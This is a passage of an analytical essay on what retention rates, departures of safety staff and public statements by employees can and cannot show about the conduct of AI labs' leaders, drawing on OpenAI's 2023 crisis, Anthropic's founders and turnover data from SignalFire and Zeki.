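The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this process in 1987, in his theory of attraction, selection and attrition. He argued that three things shape an organisation's staff: people apply where they expect to fit in, employers prefer applicants who resemble the staff they already have, and people who don't fit in leave. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, restate the theory but consider it too simple for real organisations.

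Schneider later tested its main prediction, that colleagues resemble each other. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that their personalities differed from one organisation to the next. A single snapshot can't show which filter was responsible, or whether the likeness was growing. In *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, In-Sue Oh and four colleagues therefore measured personality at several points in time and examined each filter separately. They found that organisations become more uniform as the years pass, according to Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*

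The first filter, however, looked weak in *Do People Make the Place?*, in which Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave people job offers from two organisations and recorded which they accepted. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured.

Colleagues may also be alike for reasons that have little to do with their employer. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations, and found similar personalities within occupations as well as within organisations (*A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*). An AI lab's researchers might therefore think alike because they are researchers. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) lists socialisation as a further cause, meaning that people grow more alike by working together. Where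 that happens, some employees do change, unlike those in the imaginary lab.

These researchers all measured personality, but the question about a lab is what its staff think of their leaders' conduct. Distrusting the boss seems a more direct reason to resign than having an unusual personality, so the third filter may well be stronger for opinions than for personality, though these studies can't confirm it.

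### Who had left OpenAI before the letter

Some of the people best placed to doubt Sam Altman left OpenAI almost three years before its staff demanded his return in November 2023. Fortune reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei left in December 2020 to form Anthropic, and that the rest of Anthropic's founding group had left by early 2021. None of them could be counted among the staff who signed the demand or those who refused.

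If fifteen such people had stayed and all had refused to sign, the letter would have had 747 signatures from 785 employees, or 95% instead of 97%, and the headlines would have been the same. Their absence mattered more because of what they knew. Dario Amodei had written some of the memos about Altman's alleged deceptions, and colleagues who joined later could not casually ask him about them at work. If he had stayed, he might have signed anyway, as Sutskever did despite his own memo.

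### Who left afterwards

Many of the best-known signers have since left, as have many safety staff whose names were not on the published letter. In the table, "no" means the person's name was not on the letter's last published version, which had 702 names. If the final count of 747 is right, 45 of the 68 employees missing from that version signed later, so a "no" doesn't prove that someone refused to sign.

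| Left | Who | Work at OpenAI | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Andrej Karpathy | founding member | no |
| February 2024 | William Saunders | Superalignment | no |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | governance research | no |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | chief scientist | yes |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | head of alignment | no |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | co-founder | yes |
| September 2024 | Mira Murati | chief technology officer | yes |
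| September 2024 | Bob McGrew | chief research officer | yes |
| September 2024 | Barret Zoph | vice president of research | yes |
| Around the end of 2024 | Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness | yes |
| August 2026 | Brad Lightcap | former chief operating officer | yes |

Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced their departures on the same day. Altman called the changes amicable and uncoordinated, according to Hetzner's *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (2024). Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* (2026) reported that Lightcap left after eight years. 王's *突发：OpenAI“1号商务员工”离职，或将创业* (2026) adds that Altman publicly thanked Lightcap and looked forward to working with him again, so Lightcap's exit is poor evidence of a quarrel.

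Press reports don't show how many of the first people on the letter's list still work at OpenAI. The three executives whom Reuters named as signers on the day, Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap, have all left. Departures are easier to trace among the seventeen members of the leadership team whom Altman praised by first name in a message that OpenAI published on his return. At least eight of them have left: Murati, Lightcap, McGrew, Schulman, Leike, Srinivas Narayanan, Hannah Wong and Diane Yoon.

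Employees missing from the published list seem to have left faster than those on it. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* found that 41 of the 702 listed signers, about 6%, had left by September 2024. Of the 68 employees not on the list, at least ten, or 15%, had left by then: Karpathy, Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato and Yuri Burda. Both figures are probably too low, since they rely on public records and press reports. Nearly all of the ten had worked on safety or policy, which may explain their departures better than their absence from the list does. One of the ten, Aschenbrenner, left because OpenAI dismissed him.

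Even this difference barely changes the listed signers' share of the company, which was 91% in November 2023 and would have been 92% among those of that staff who were left by September 2024. New hires changed the workforce far more. OpenAI had grown from about 770 employees to 1,700, so at least 980 of them, more than half, had joined after the crisis. They knew how it had ended when they accepted the job. Who applied and who was hired probably shaped opinion at OpenAI in that period more than who left.

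### The safety teams

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left by August 2024, and that those who remained were "increasingly marginalized". He is a critic who had himself resigned, but the names of those who left make his estimate believable.

As a hypothetical example, if 15 of the 30 had trusted the leadership and 15 had not, and 2 of the first group and 12 of the second had left, the share who trusted it would have risen from 50% to 81%. Because those 14 departures are less than 2% of a company of 770, a poll of all staff would barely change, even though trust had risen sharply in the group most likely to know whether OpenAI was keeping its safety commitments.

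OpenAI also closed two of the teams. It had announced the Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The company disbanded the team in 2024, after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, announced they were leaving, according to NBC DFW. Later that year, it dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. Staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell told the court that she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, The Mendocino Voice reported. A lab can therefore lose its most worried employees without dismissing them, by ending the work they came to do.

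Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, left OpenAI and joined Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2026), which cited the Financial Times. OpenAI's safety head, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

OpenAI still employed many dozens of people on AI safety after the first wave of exits. Fortune (2024) asked that May whether they shared their former colleagues' concerns and, if so, whether they felt able to say so. Outsiders can't answer either question from the number of safety staff who stayed.

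### Counting from a fixed date

Medical researchers avoid a similar mistake by following everyone who started a treatment, including those who gave it up. A study of a lab could do the same by choosing a date, listing everyone who worked there that day, and later asking all of them the same questions, including those who have left.

In the imaginary lab, such a survey would find 86% support among the 73 who stayed and 26% among the 27 who left (7 of 27). Weighting each group by its size gives 0.73 × 86% + 0.27 × 26%, or 70%, the original figure. The gap between 86% and 26% also shows that the departures were far from random. If leavers and stayers gave the same answers, an outsider could fairly safely rely on a survey of current staff.

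A researcher will rarely reach everyone, but may not need to. Suppose all 73 stayers answer but only 15 of the 27 leavers do, and 4 of those 15 are supporters. The 12 who don't answer might all be critics or all be supporters, so between 67 and 79 of the original 100 support the leadership. Even 79% is lower than the 86% that a survey of current staff would show.

The published letter provides most of a list of OpenAI's staff in November 2023. Sherwood News has used it to trace where the signers went, with help from a company that analyses public employment records, but this doesn't show what they think. Their views can change a good deal. Gretchen Krueger and Ryan Lowe both signed in 2023, but by 2025 both had left and opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure, Fortune reported. A poll of OpenAI's staff in 2025 would have missed their opposition because they no longer worked there.

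Lists of departing executives don't show what became of the people who signed in 2023, because they mix people who joined at different times. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least eleven senior exits between April and mid-July 2026. One was Fidji Simo, who gave up her full-time post because of illness and had joined only in 2025, after the signing.

### Leavers are a selected group too

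Former employees may be no more representative than current ones. They may exaggerate the lab's faults to justify leaving, or work for a competitor. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all went to Anthropic, which benefits if people distrust OpenAI. In the imaginary lab, the leavers are less representative than the stayers, since their 26% is further from the true 70% than the stayers' 86%.

Leavers who speak in public are an even less representative group. If only five of the 27 gave interviews and all five were critics, a newspaper reader would see no support for the lab among former staff, and would not hear about the two who left for better pay or the one who moved to Lisbon.

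This is a good reason not to replace a survey of current staff with one of former staff, but it doesn't justify leaving out either group. A survey of everyone employed on a fixed date, including those who have since left, would cover both in their real proportions. People's answers may still be biased, so the survey should be anonymous and ask about things they saw, such as whether a promised safety review took place. The survey's timing also matters because OpenAI released its former employees from their non-disparagement agreements only in 2024, as Newsday reported.

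The date is harder to choose, because the staff on any date have already passed through the same filters. A count that starts in November 2023 leaves out the Amodeis. One that starts in early December 2020 would probably include them, but it would miss at least 370 of the 770 people who worked at OpenAI when the board dismissed Altman, because they had joined within the previous year. To include both groups, a researcher would have to follow everyone who had ever worked there.

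## What does a lab with few departures show?

Counting the people who leave a lab is easier than tracing them and asking what they think. Two firms have counted departures from the main AI labs, and Anthropic ranks first for retention in both counts. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) calls retention "a culture report card", but retention may not be a good measure of the leaders' conduct.

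### Two ways of counting

The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), by the venture capital firm SignalFire, measures retention as the share of hires still employed at the end of their second year. These hires had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). SignalFire took the dates from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. It counted Meta as a whole company because Meta's AI division has no LinkedIn page of its own, so the Meta figure mostly covers people who don't work on AI.

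Zeki Data, a British data firm, measured the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired for each person who leaves in the same period. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki used public information about 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, interns and non-technical staff. DeepMind's ratio covers the third quarter of 2026, and the others cover 2025.

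| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

DeepMind is near the top of one column and at the bottom of the other. Much of this difference probably reflects a real change, since Zeki put DeepMind's ratio at about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. SignalFire stopped following its group in early 2025, before many of DeepMind's best-known researchers left.

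Both firms depend on people updating their profiles. Jackson names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but whose public profiles did not yet show it. Missed departures matter most where few people leave. If Zeki missed half of the people who left Anthropic, the true ratio would be about 11 to 1.

SignalFire's group at Anthropic was also small, since the company had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Treating 85 people as a random sample gives a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, so Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind is too small to be meaningful. Its 13-point lead over OpenAI is probably more than chance. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also noted that small headcounts and short histories make retention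 at the new labs hard to assess.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, gives 80% as Anthropic's retention rate for employees hired over the last two years, but SignalFire's figure excludes them. It describes a few dozen early recruits, and Anthropic now has more than 5,000 staff.

Keeping 80% of a group for two years is also less remarkable than it sounds, because it means losing about 11% a year (0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8). In an August 2025 study, SignalFire found that just over 52% of engineers at established technology companies stay four years, or a loss of about 15% a year. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts yearly attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. Anthropic's early staff therefore stayed roughly as long as engineers at big technology companies usually do, while OpenAI's left somewhat faster.

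### Growth can hide departures

A lab can have a high arrivals-to-departures ratio because few people leave or because it is hiring very fast. Suppose it starts the year with N employees, grows by a fraction g and loses a fraction a. It has to hire gN people to grow and another aN to replace those who left, so

hires per leaver = (g + a) / a = 1 + g / a

Two labs could each lose 20% of their staff in a year and still have very different ratios of hires to departures. If one doubles in size, its ratio is 1 + 1.0 / 0.2, or 6 to 1. If the other grows by a fifth, its ratio is 1 + 0.2 / 0.2, or 2 to 1. Employees are equally likely to leave either lab, but a headline comparing the ratios would make the first look three times as good at keeping them.

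The leaving rate is the growth rate divided by one less than the ratio. Zeki estimated that since 2022 research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Anthropic's leaving rate is then 152% / 21, or about 7% a year.

| Lab | Growth per year | Hires per leaver | Leaving rate implied by Zeki | Leaving rate implied by SignalFire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
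| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 7% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 21% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 | 27% | 12% |

Anthropic still does best, but its lead is smaller than it looks from the ratios. If it had lost 7% of its staff while growing only as fast as DeepMind, its ratio would have been under 5 to 1 instead of 22 to 1.

These leaving rates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios cover a single year or, for DeepMind, a single quarter that had not ended when Zeki compiled its data. DeepMind's 27% is the least reliable. According to Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, DeepMind's total headcount more than doubled between 2023 and March 2026 but rose by only 2.5% in 2026. If the number of researchers and engineers Zeki counted had grown that slowly, a ratio of 2 to 1 would mean that 2.5% of them left in a year. Revelio's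 figure covers all staff and perhaps only part of a year, so it can't simply replace Zeki's, but the estimated leaving rate depends heavily on the growth rate used.

The rates also divide the number of leavers by the headcount at the start of the year. Anthropic's staff grew to about two and a half times its size during a typical year, and some of the leavers had joined that same year. Its leaving rate would be about 4% if measured against the average headcount.

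SignalFire published its own, very different ratios in August 2025. OODA Loop reported that 2.68 engineers joined Anthropic for each one who left, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. At a lab growing by 152% a year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean a leaving rate of 90%, which contradicts SignalFire's own finding that 80% of Anthropic's hires stayed two years. Anthropic has grown very fast, from 85 people to about 5,300 in under four years, so the 2.68 is probably too low or measures something else. Either way, these ratios are too uncertain to quote as settled facts about the company.

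### Why else would people stay?

DeepMind's recent history suggests that turnover is a poor measure of conduct. The lab once boasted that no one ever left (Fortune, 2026). Three current and two former employees told Fortune that this had changed because rivals were offering a great deal of cash, OpenAI and Anthropic had shares that might soon rise sharply, morale was sinking, and staff were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were "suddenly" building products for Google. Hardly any of these complaints concern honesty or safety commitments. The exception may be DeepMind's stricter publishing rules, which bear on candour towards the public because they reportedly made it harder to release research that exposed weaknesses in its products.

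Low turnover may reflect good conduct, but it can have other causes, just as high turnover can have causes other than bad conduct. If good conduct is what keeps people at a lab, resignations should increase when the lab breaks a promise, first among the people who know about it. A researcher could test this by comparing departures in the six months before and after each of the lab's known lapses, both on the affected teams and elsewhere. If departures didn't change even on the affected teams, something else was keeping people there.

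Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors the explanation that employees stay because they believe in the lab's stated mission. In the summer of 2025, when Meta was making enormous offers to AI researchers, he refused to match them. Jackson reports him saying that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which could not be bought, and that some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Turning down a much larger salary shows more commitment than staying without an offer. But Amodei didn't say how many employees had refused, and Sam Altman similarly boasted that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Employees can also believe in a mission that their leaders neglect. An anonymous poll could separate the two by asking staff, in separate questions, whether they believe in the mission and whether the lab kept a particular promise. If believers who say the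 lab broke its promise stay as long as everyone else, they are staying because of the mission.

Staff who will soon be able to sell their shares have another reason to wait before leaving. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, some researchers changed jobs specifically to get equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing. Anthropic's staff can now sell in stages, which makes a good test possible during 2027. If departures jump each time a batch of shares becomes sellable, mainly among the people who own those shares, they were staying for the stock. If hardly anyone leaves even after selling, that would be much better evidence of contentment than any retention rate from before the listing. A single departure won't settle the question. Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026) reported one six days after trading began, but Blomfield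 had joined only in July and could have left for many other reasons.

Contracts can also keep people in place. Nolan reports that DeepMind enforces non-compete clauses that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay. California's courts don't enforce such clauses, so comparing researchers who do similar work in London and California would show how much the clauses affect departures. They should also discourage moves to rival labs more than moves to universities. They may also make departures appear late in the data, since a researcher who is paid not to work for a year might keep listing DeepMind as their employer.

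At a fast-growing lab, many people have not stayed long enough for their staying to mean much. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee at Anthropic has been there about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This isn't a company figure, but it fits the lab's growth rate. A workforce growing steadily by 152% a year was half its present size nine months ago, so even if nobody left, half the staff would have joined since then. The same calculation gives about a year for OpenAI and nearly three years for DeepMind. Someone who joined within the past nine months may not yet have seen the leaders keep or break a commitment.

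The remedy is to compare people at the same point in their service, as SignalFire did. Short tenure can't explain its 80% retention rate, because everyone in the group had two years in which to leave. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They may have had unusual reasons to stay. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The two-year retention rate of people who joined in 2024 would now be more useful than the 80% figure.

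Finally, employees may stay because they think the other labs are worse. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists whether a lab's leaders will use their power responsibly among the things top researchers weigh. Someone who rates Anthropic's leaders at four out of ten and everyone else's at three will stay at Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for it. SignalFire pointed out that a fashionable start-up would attract people anyway, so these figures are only some evidence of how engineers rank the labs, and they don't show that the top-ranked lab behaves well.

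The arrival of a new employer is more informative. Nolan reports that Mira Murati had recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her company in February 2025. They had counted as loyal until they had somewhere else to go. OpenAI also reportedly offered researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and sometimes $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop them joining Ilya Sutskever's new lab. A low leaving rate bought this way should not count in a company's favour, so a careful study would record who received a counteroffer.

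### Who leaves, and why

A count of departures gives the same weight to a sales manager who moves to another city and a safety researcher who resigns over a broken promise. The researcher's departure is much better evidence about the lab's conduct. Safety staff know more about how a lab handles risk, and they often took the job because they cared about safety. Their skills are also in demand, so they can find other work if they are unhappy.

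Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab has 5,000 employees, 50 of whom work on safety. Each year, 10% of the other employees leave, however the leaders behave. Among the safety staff, 10% leave if the leaders behave well and 30% if they behave badly.

| | Good conduct | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff who leave | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Other staff who leave | 495 of 4,950 | 495 of 4,950 |
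| Leaving rate for the whole lab | 10.0% | 10.2% |

An outsider who sees only the total could never detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points, because it is smaller than the normal variation from year to year. They would need to count the safety team separately to see three times as many departures.

People's stated reasons for leaving also help show whether a departure reflects on a lab's conduct. Thariq, who worked on Anthropic's coding tool, left in October 2026 and said that he trusted his colleagues to lead its mission (EconoTimes, *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year*, 2026). Axios reported that Lilian Weng left Murati's company that summer because being a co-founder was damaging her health. Neither departure reflects badly on the leaders. Jan Leike, however, left OpenAI complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety, which is a claim about conduct.

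Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 also concerned safety. He had worked there for three years, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts. He was one of about 5,000 employees, yet outsiders probably learned more from his departure than from the several hundred others a company that size has in a year, because he explained what worried him. It is less clear how much they learned about Anthropic in particular. He warned that AI labs in general are gambling with people's lives, and someone who believes that would have had reason to leave any of them. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger stayed, so a retention rate would count the two men differently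 even though they agreed on the main point.

Praise from a departing employee, like Sutskever's farewell to OpenAI, is weak evidence of good conduct, because the employee may want a reference or fear a lawsuit. Specific complaints deserve more weight, particularly if they include something others can check, such as the date of a skipped review.

### None out of twenty

Even if departures from the safety team are the ones to watch, such teams are small, so a year without any can easily be luck. Suppose each of 20 people has a chance a of leaving in a year and they decide independently. The probability that none of them leaves is (1 − a)^20, which is 5% when a is about 14%. So a year with no departures among 20 people can't rule out a true leaving rate of nearly 14% a year at the usual 95% level.

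| Team size | Highest yearly leaving rate compatible with no departures (95% level) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

Dividing three by the number of people gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest teams. Watching a team for longer lowers the limit just as watching a bigger team does. If the same 20 people all stayed for three years, the limit would fall to about 5% a year.

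If staff left at the 9% annual rate that SignalFire found among engineers at large technology companies, about one in seven teams of 20 would lose no one in a year. A big lab has many teams that size, so its press office could nearly always find one to publicize.

Suppose each of the 20 people on the team has a 9% chance of leaving in a year if the lab's conduct is good and a 14% chance if it is bad. A year without departures then has a likelihood ratio of (0.91 / 0.86) to the power of 20, or about 3.1, and raises an observer's belief in good conduct from 50% to 76%. This assumes that the 20 people decide independently. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.1, as in the example of the 2023 letter, they provide only about as much evidence as seven independent people. The ratio then falls to about 1.5, and the belief rises only to 60%.

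### Anthropic's seven founders

Anthropic's founders are an even smaller group, but much better informed. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, and in mid-2026 InterCapital described the last five as anchoring the company's technical leadership. All seven still appear to work there. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic named the Amodeis and "our five other co-founders" as the initial members of the company that holds the founders' votes. Membership doesn't prove that they still work at Anthropic, but a photograph in Nolan's article also shows the Amodeis with other co-founders at the Nasdaq ceremony in November.

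Anthropic has kept all its founders for more than five years, which is unusual. Sutskever's start-up lost its chief executive to Meta, and by the summer of 2026 Murati's had lost four co-founders within a year, according to Axios. Anthropic's founders had also shown that they would leave a lab over its conduct. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left OpenAI mainly because it thought the company's leaders were careless about safety and not trustworthy enough to control such powerful technology, although some added that Dario Amodei and Altman had personal conflicts. People who have left once for that reason seem more likely than most to do it again, so the fact that none of the founders has left Anthropic is decent evidence that they don't consider one another dishonest.

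The founders' decision to stay is much weaker evidence about how Anthropic treats anyone else. They run the company, so by staying they are mostly approving of their own decisions. They also have strong reasons to stay that have nothing to do with conduct. Founders must wait much longer than staff to sell their shares, according to the German article *Anthropic* (2026). They would also lose control of the company to an outside trust if enough of them left, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A founder who had begun to doubt the others might stay to keep a say in what they do.

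This sample is small too. Seven people over nearly six years make about 40 person-years without a departure, which is still compatible with a leaving rate of 7% a year. Even that figure assumes they decide independently, but two of the seven are siblings and all of them left OpenAI for the same new company. A resignation by any one of them over a safety commitment would be far more informative than another year in which all seven stay.

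## Which public statements by current staff carry information?

A retention rate counts all remaining employees equally, whatever they think of the lab. Their public statements could reveal their opinions, but these statements are skewed toward praise. An employee who posts that the lab is careful and well run takes almost no risk, while one who posts that it is reckless may lose their job, some unvested equity and the goodwill of colleagues. Outsiders therefore hear much more praise than the staff as a whole would give in private, even if nobody lies.

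The table uses invented figures for two labs with 100 employees each. At both labs, 10% of employees who approve of the leaders' conduct praise it publicly in a given year, but only 1% of those who disapprove criticise it publicly.

| | Lab that behaves well | Lab that behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who approve | 80 | 40 |
| Staff who disapprove | 20 | 60 |
| Public praise expected in a year | 8 | 4 |
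| Public criticism expected in a year | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Praise as a share of all statements | 98% | 87% |

A single statement from staff at either lab will probably be praise. Praise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it raises a belief in good conduct from 50% to 53%, while a criticism lowers it to 16%. If critics spoke up as readily as admirers, praise would raise the belief to 67% and criticism would lower it only to 25%. Because criticizing the lab is risky, praise is almost worthless as evidence and criticism is stronger evidence than it would otherwise be.

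Critics of a lab face pressures besides money. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, wrote in 2024 that as far as she could recall, the threat of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. In comments that Zvi reproduces, she named confidentiality agreements, the wish to be a neutral expert, and informal retaliation as stronger pressures on researchers. For example, a lab's managers might lose interest in joint research or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.

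### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that a seller's silence can be strong evidence of a bad product. They assumed that sellers know how good their product is, can prove it at no cost, and can withhold information but not lie.

The same reasoning would apply to five labs whose conduct deserves five different ratings, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), if each could publish a document proving its rating. If all five kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, which is 3, so the labs rated 4 and 5 would gain by publishing. Outsiders would then know that a silent lab deserved a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so the lab rated 3 would publish as well. That would lower the average for silent labs to 1.5, so the lab rated 2 would publish, and only the worst lab would still be silent.

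This argument fails if some employees have promised to keep quiet. Suppose employees hold the documents and want their labs to look good, but some have signed secrecy agreements and outsiders can't tell which. If 80 out of 100 employees have signed, all 80 are silent, and their labs have an average rating of 3. Of the 20 who are free to speak, the 8 at the two worst labs also choose to stay silent, and their labs average 1.5. Outsiders should therefore expect a silent employee's lab to have a rating of (80 × 3 + 8 × 1.5) / 88, or about 2.9.

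| Employees who must keep quiet | Average rating of a silent employee's lab |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| 20% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 2.9 |

Secrecy agreements are common at AI labs, and many employees know nothing about their leaders' conduct, so an employee's silence is closer to the bottom row than the top. A lab's leaders, by contrast, can usually choose to release the lab's information. OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings about Altman but not the report. Its directors may have wanted to protect witnesses or avoid lawsuits, but Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies much better to them than to an engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

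Secrecy can also make criticism look weaker than it is. The June 2024 open letter on vested equity and criticism, known as Right to Warn, made no detailed accusation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. Daniel Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested the charges might seem thin because the signers' agreements forbade them to say more. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a similar incident, in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval.

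### What makes a defence believable?

A defence of a lab is good evidence only if it would be harder to write at a lab that had behaved badly. "Our leaders care deeply about safety" is equally easy to write at either kind of lab. "I ran the safety review for our last model, and we delayed the launch by three weeks because of it" is much harder to write if no review took place, because colleagues would know it was false.

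The second statement is more informative partly because it describes an event that others can check. The speaker also took part in the event, whereas an engineer on a consumer app who says the same thing may only be repeating what a manager told the staff.

A defender is also more credible if they admit faults. Someone who is only trying to please the boss would normally leave them out, so an employee who writes that the lab broke one promise but kept another is more believable about the second. The fault should be serious and not already public. Admitting that the lab "sometimes moves too fast" adds little credibility, because that fault can pass for a strength.

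A defence deserves more trust if the speaker would suffer for getting it wrong. Researchers who sign their names to a claim risk their reputations, as long as the claim is precise enough to refute.

Neel Nanda's statement about Right to Warn does well on most of these points. Seven of the letter's thirteen signers gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post. Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only one of the seven still working at a lab. He wrote that his reason for signing was not "anything I want to warn about" at either company. He had publicly signed a letter that his managers might dislike, so he probably didn't say this just to please them. But he could only speak about what he had seen, and he didn't describe any of it.

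### Achiam and the right to warn

Right to Warn asked labs to accept four principles. Labs would drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and support a culture of open criticism. They would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information public after other channels had failed.

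Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly told the signers that they were making a serious error. He thought whistleblowers needed some protection, but that the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to denounce a launch afterwards.

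These are arguments about policy, so a reader can judge them without trusting Achiam. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, replied that the public could not tell whether a lab was keeping its voluntary commitments, and that an employee who found a breach might have nobody to tell except the lab. Zvi thought Achiam exaggerated, but agreed that the fourth principle went too far.

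Achiam also made a claim about conduct when he wrote that people worried about advanced AI "have basically been free to care about it in public", with the support of lab leaders, as long as they kept confidential information secret. He knew first-hand how OpenAI treated him, and his colleagues could contradict him if he was wrong. But his statement is poor evidence of what happened to people whose criticism went further than his.

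The evidence is mixed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, which suggests that they didn't feel free to sign by name. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had also gone well beyond protecting confidential information. But the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that staff had been able to disagree openly until then. They were in dispute with the company and had no reason to flatter it, so their account supports Achiam more than another loyal employee's would. He was probably right that staff could warn about the dangers of AI in general, but less right that they could criticize OpenAI itself.

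Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed Achiam's prediction about meetings. She wrote that colleagues had "proactively drawn" her into discussions about launches to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop one. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for employees to report breaches of its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safety measures the company promises to take as its models grow more capable. Her defence is more informative than general praise because she described her own experience and a hotline that others could confirm exists. It would be stronger if she had named a launch that someone's concerns had delayed.

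### Two defences from 2026

In July 2026, Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he strongly agreed with the company's stated position that humans should stay in control of AI development and that democratic processes should decide its speed. Anyone can check that OpenAI took this position, but Wolfe didn't say whether its leaders acted on it. His call for greater openness about how labs train their models and use them internally was more useful, since he presumably thought the labs weren't open enough.

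Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the company after its stock-market listing in November. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), he said that rapid development and safety did not necessarily conflict, and promised that Anthropic would not speed up the training and release of models until it had enough confidence in their safety. Amodei knows more about Anthropic than almost anyone, but nobody could check this promise when he made it, and it will be hard to check later because he alone can say how much confidence is enough.

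| Speaker | Can others check it? | First-hand? | Admits faults at own lab? | Cost if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam, OpenAI, 2024 | partly | yes, about himself | hardly | colleagues could contradict him |
| Askell, Anthropic, 2024 | partly | yes | no | colleagues could contradict her |
| Wolfe, OpenAI, 2026 | only the stated policy | unclear | only by implication | small |
| Amodei, Anthropic, 2026 | not yet | yes | no | small while the promise is vague |

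An Anthropic spokesperson made a better defence the same month by saying that the company had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to allow more time for security. A delay costs money, and many employees would know if it had not happened. Outsiders could learn more by asking which model it was and how long the delay lasted.

### A petition the bosses signed too

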